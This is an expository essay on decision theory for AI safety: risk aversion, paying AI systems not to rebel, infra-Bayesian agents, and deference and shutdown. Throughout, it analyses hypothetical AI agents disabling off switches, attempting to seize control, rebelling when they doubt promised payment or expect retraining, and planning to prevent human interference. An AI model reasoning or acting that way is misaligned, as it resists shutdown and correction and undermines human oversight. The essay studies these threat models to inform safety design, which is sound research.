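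Suppose an AI system has a 90% chance of finishing its task if it leaves its off switch alone and a 95% chance if it disables the switch, and disabling it has no downside. Both kinds of agent disable it. A maxmin agent, or one that follows the unanimity rule, also disables it if doing so makes success more likely under every probability function in its set.

Caution can make the agent more dangerous. Suppose disabling the switch takes effort, which lowers the value of success to 0.93. An expected-utility maximizer now leaves the switch alone, since 0.95 × 0.93 ≈ 0.88 is less than 0.9. An agent with r(p) = p² still disables it, since 0.95² × 0.93 ≈ 0.84 is more than 0.9² = 0.81. This agent gives extra weight to the last few percentage points of the probability of success, as in the Allais choices.

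The same agent can be much safer than an expected-utility maximizer when it has something to lose. Suppose an attempt to seize control has a 0.6 probability of success, where success is worth 1 and failure 0. The attempt is worth 0.6 to an expected-utility maximizer and 0.6² = 0.36 to an agent with r(p) = p². The table compares two things people might offer the agent instead.

| Offer | EU of the offer | REU of the offer | EU agent | REU agent |
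|---|---|---|---|---|
| A secure share worth 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | Seizes control | Takes the share |
| A share worth 1 that it keeps with probability 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | Seizes control | Seizes control |

The offers have the same expected utility, but only the secure one restrains the cautious agent. Even a share worth 0.5 won't restrain the agent if it thinks its chance of keeping the share is below about 85%, since 0.85² × 0.5 ≈ 0.36. An AI that expects its developers to retrain or replace it may well have that much doubt. A secure share also won't restrain the agent if its chance of seizing control exceeds about 71%.

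A maxmin agent's choice depends on which facts it is unsure of. If its chance of seizing control could be anything from 0.3 to 0.9, it evaluates the attempt using the lowest probability, 0.3, and takes a secure share worth 0.5 instead. But suppose it knows that its chance of seizing control is 0.6 and is very unsure whether people will keep their promises. If its probability of keeping a share worth 1 ranges from 0.2 to 1, it evaluates the offer using 0.2 and tries to seize control, although an agent that set this probability at 0.8 would have taken the share. The unanimity rule doesn't settle either case, so it permits the agent to try to seize control in both.

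### Paying an AI not to rebel

Thornley and the philosopher William MacAskill propose a way to give AI systems a safe alternative in *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), published by the research organisation Forethought. Developers would pay AI systems wages to spend as they liked, and would train them to value each extra dollar less than the one before. In their main example, an AI with wealth of w dollars has the utility

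u(w) = 1 − e^(−0.01w).

This never exceeds 1, so not even control of the universe is worth more than 1. Suppose the AI thinks a rebellion has a 50% chance of success and would leave it with nothing if it failed. It also thinks there is a 51% chance that people will pay the x dollars they have promised. Rebelling has an expected utility of 0.5, and cooperating has one of 0.51 × (1 − e^(−0.01x)), which is higher once x reaches about $394. If the AI discounts future money at 10% a year, a promise of about 10 cents a day forever is worth that much. An AI whose utility was proportional to its resources would demand 98% of the universe to cooperate at the same odds.

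In a reply to a reader of Forethought's newsletter, the proposal's defenders point out that this kind of risk aversion is compatible with maximizing expected utility. The AI resembles Alice, who had little use for more than her bus fare, rather than Bob. Buchak's risk function would be a poor substitute. For an agent with r(p) = p² and utility proportional to its resources, a 50% chance of the universe is worth as much as a certain quarter of it. A 51% chance of payment gets a weight of only 0.26, so people would have to offer 96% of the universe to match that. Even if payment were certain, they would have to offer a quarter.

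Another advantage of the exponential function is that the agent's caution doesn't fade as it plans further ahead. The agent refuses a single coin flip to win $110 or lose $100, and it also refuses 200 of them, whereas a resolute REU agent may accept the 200 although it would refuse one. The exponential agent's choices also don't depend on how much it already owns or what other independent risks it faces, so a trainer can more easily tell whether an answer is correct.

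The proposal fails against an AI that is almost certain its rebellion would succeed, because people can't make payment more likely than the rebellion's success. Thornley and MacAskill hope to make deals with earlier, weaker systems, which could reveal that they are misaligned or help with safety research. Too much risk aversion is also a problem, because if the 0.01 in the formula were 1, the AI would prefer a 99% chance of getting away with stealing $10 to a 51% chance of a $394 payment.

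Critics in an online discussion of *Risk-Averse AIs* suggested that training might make a scheming AI cautious about everything, including making deals. They also thought that a failed takeover would alarm people more than evidence obtained through a deal would. The first objection is more serious because the plan depends on AI systems applying what they learn about small sums to a choice that no one can rehearse.

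Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, tested how far such training carries over. They gave a copy of each model a short list of first-person statements, including the formula, that described the desired attitude. They then trained the model to respond to open-ended situations as that copy did. The training did not include the menus of numerical gambles that they later used as a test.

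On those menus, two Gemma models nearly matched the copies that could see the list, while two Qwen models improved much less. When the question format changed, however, the best-trained Qwen models did better than Qwen models trained directly on the menus. The larger Gemma model became too cautious on every question designed to test the exact degree of risk aversion. All four models also developed a stronger preference for short-term reward, which nobody had intended. The results show that developers can instil risk aversion in models of this size, but choices about hypothetical money are weak evidence of how an AI would act if it could really seize control.

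### Whose attitude to risk?

Even a well-behaved AI assistant may make choices its user would reject if it maximizes expected payoff, because most people are at least moderately risk averse. A user might prefer a sure $30 to a coin flip for $100, for instance, but a risk-neutral assistant would choose the coin flip. Hayley Clatterbuck and colleagues discuss this problem in *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (2024). It is a practical problem, since most newer models are close to risk neutral, according to *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) by Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues, which found Claude Opus 5 and 5.5 to be exceptions.

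Clatterbuck and colleagues don't think the obvious remedy, giving each assistant its user's attitude to risk, is clearly right. They argue that whether it is right depends on what alignment should achieve, why risk attitudes matter to people, how the assistant is built and how it relates to the user. According to a summary of *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems*, an assistant matched to a reckless user could also endanger others, and there may be nobody to hold accountable for the harm.

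Johanna Thoma, Weisberg's co-author, has argued that it is often unclear whether an artificial agent acts for its individual user or for the developer or regulator who decides how thousands of such agents behave. Suppose 10,000 people who share Bob's attitude to risk each face his choice. Each prefers the sure $30. But a developer who considers all the choices together compares a sure $300,000 with 10,000 independent coin flips, which pay $500,000 on average with a standard deviation of only $5,000. With Bob's own risk function, the flips score about $497,000, so the developer prefers them. The same attitude to risk therefore leads to opposite choices, depending on whose gamble it is. The developer's choice maximizes the total but leaves about half the users with nothing.

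Even an assistant with the right attitude to risk may not act on it. In *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints*, Daniel Jarne Ornia and colleagues (2025) study agents that must stop when their resources run out. The person an agent works for may not face the same limit, so the agent can become more cautious or more reckless than that person would want.

### Preparing for the worst case

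Kosoy and Alexander Appel published the foundations of infra-Bayesianism in 2020 to solve a problem about learning. A standard learning agent assigns probabilities to complete descriptions of its environment and updates those probabilities on evidence. But the real world contains the agent itself, along with other things at least as complex, so all the descriptions it can work with may be false, and the agent can still become confident in one of them.

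An infra-Bayesian hypothesis describes only part of the environment, for example that every second digit in a sequence is 0. The agent represents each hypothesis as a set of possible environments and judges each plan by how well it does in the worst of them. It also assigns ordinary probabilities to the hypotheses, so it doesn't have to treat every imaginable disaster as the worst case. If a hypothesis implies disaster whatever the agent does, it lowers every plan's score equally and doesn't affect the agent's choice.

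The update rule is what distinguishes this agent from the maxmin agent that paid $30 to stop itself from later exchanging its $100 bet on black or yellow for one on red. An infra-Bayesian agent, on learning that the ball isn't yellow, still counts what yellow would have paid. If λ is the probability of black, its two options score as follows:

- Keeping the bet: 100 × λ + 100 × (2/3 − λ) = $66.67, whatever λ is.
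- Exchanging it for red: 100 × 1/3 + 100 × (2/3 − λ), which could be as low as $33.33.

The plans have the same scores after the announcement as before it, so the agent never prefers to change its plan. It keeps its bet and has no reason to pay the $30. Like Machina's agent, it gives up separability, but its designers build this into how it learns.

Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) built the first working infra-Bayesian agent, described in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*. In one experiment, the agent repeatedly chose between two options. One paid 1 point 70% of the time, and the other paid 1 point 30% of the time. In "risky" worlds, the better-paying option also carried a small chance of losing 1,000 points. The standard agents assigned a probability to being in a risky world, but the infra-Bayesian agent did not.

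| Share of risky worlds | Agent | Catastrophe rate | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Standard, expects 99% | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Standard, expects 1% | 65% | 609.6 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 |
| 1% | Standard, expects 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 |

The infra-Bayesian agent did far better than a standard agent with badly wrong beliefs, but no better than one with correct beliefs. In mostly safe worlds, its caution hurt its performance considerably. Its designers had also built in the knowledge that traps were possible. So far the method works only for small problems in which the agent's actions don't change the situation it faces next.

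The larger limitation for safety is that the agent guards against the outcomes its own utility function ranks worst. If developers give it the wrong goal, the worst case may be one where people interfere with it, and it will plan to prevent that interference.

### Deferring to people

In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025), Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon consider an AI assistant that tries to satisfy a person's preferences but must learn them from the person's choices. The assistant can carry out a plan at once, or first let the person approve or stop the plan.

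Suppose the plan is worth 1 if the person would like it and −1 if not, and the person judges plans correctly 70% of the time. If the assistant is 60% sure that the person would like the plan, acting at once has an expected utility of 0.2, while deferring has an expected utility of 0.6 × 0.7 − 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.3, so the assistant defers. If it is 90% sure, acting is worth 0.8 and deferring only 0.6, so it acts. Benavoli and colleagues prove that when people make mistakes, an assistant stays under their supervision only if it takes account of its uncertainty about what they want. An expected-utility maximizer can do this too, because ordinary probabilities are enough to represent that uncertainty.

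Incomplete preferences matter here because developers often train AI systems by asking people which of two answers they prefer. Someone who can't compare the answers still has to pick one, and may pick the other next time. The AI treats this inconsistency as a mistake, which gives it less reason to defer to the person. Benavoli and colleagues conclude that the AI must allow for gaps in people's preferences. This is a good reason to stop forcing people to choose, but it concerns the preferences an AI learns about and doesn't show that the AI itself needs a new attitude to risk.

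One proposal for shutdown gives up continuity. If obeying a shutdown instruction has only a finite value, a sufficiently important task can outweigh it. The proposal therefore gives obedience absolute priority, so that the assistant considers its task only when choosing between equally obedient options. Bales notes that an agent that violates continuity may accept a fixed loss to avoid an arbitrarily small risk. An assistant that could always make itself slightly less likely to miss a shutdown instruction might therefore never work on its task. Thornley has proposed using incomplete preferences instead, by training agents to have a preferential gap between being shut down sooner and being shut down later, so that they won't give anything up to change when shutdown happens.
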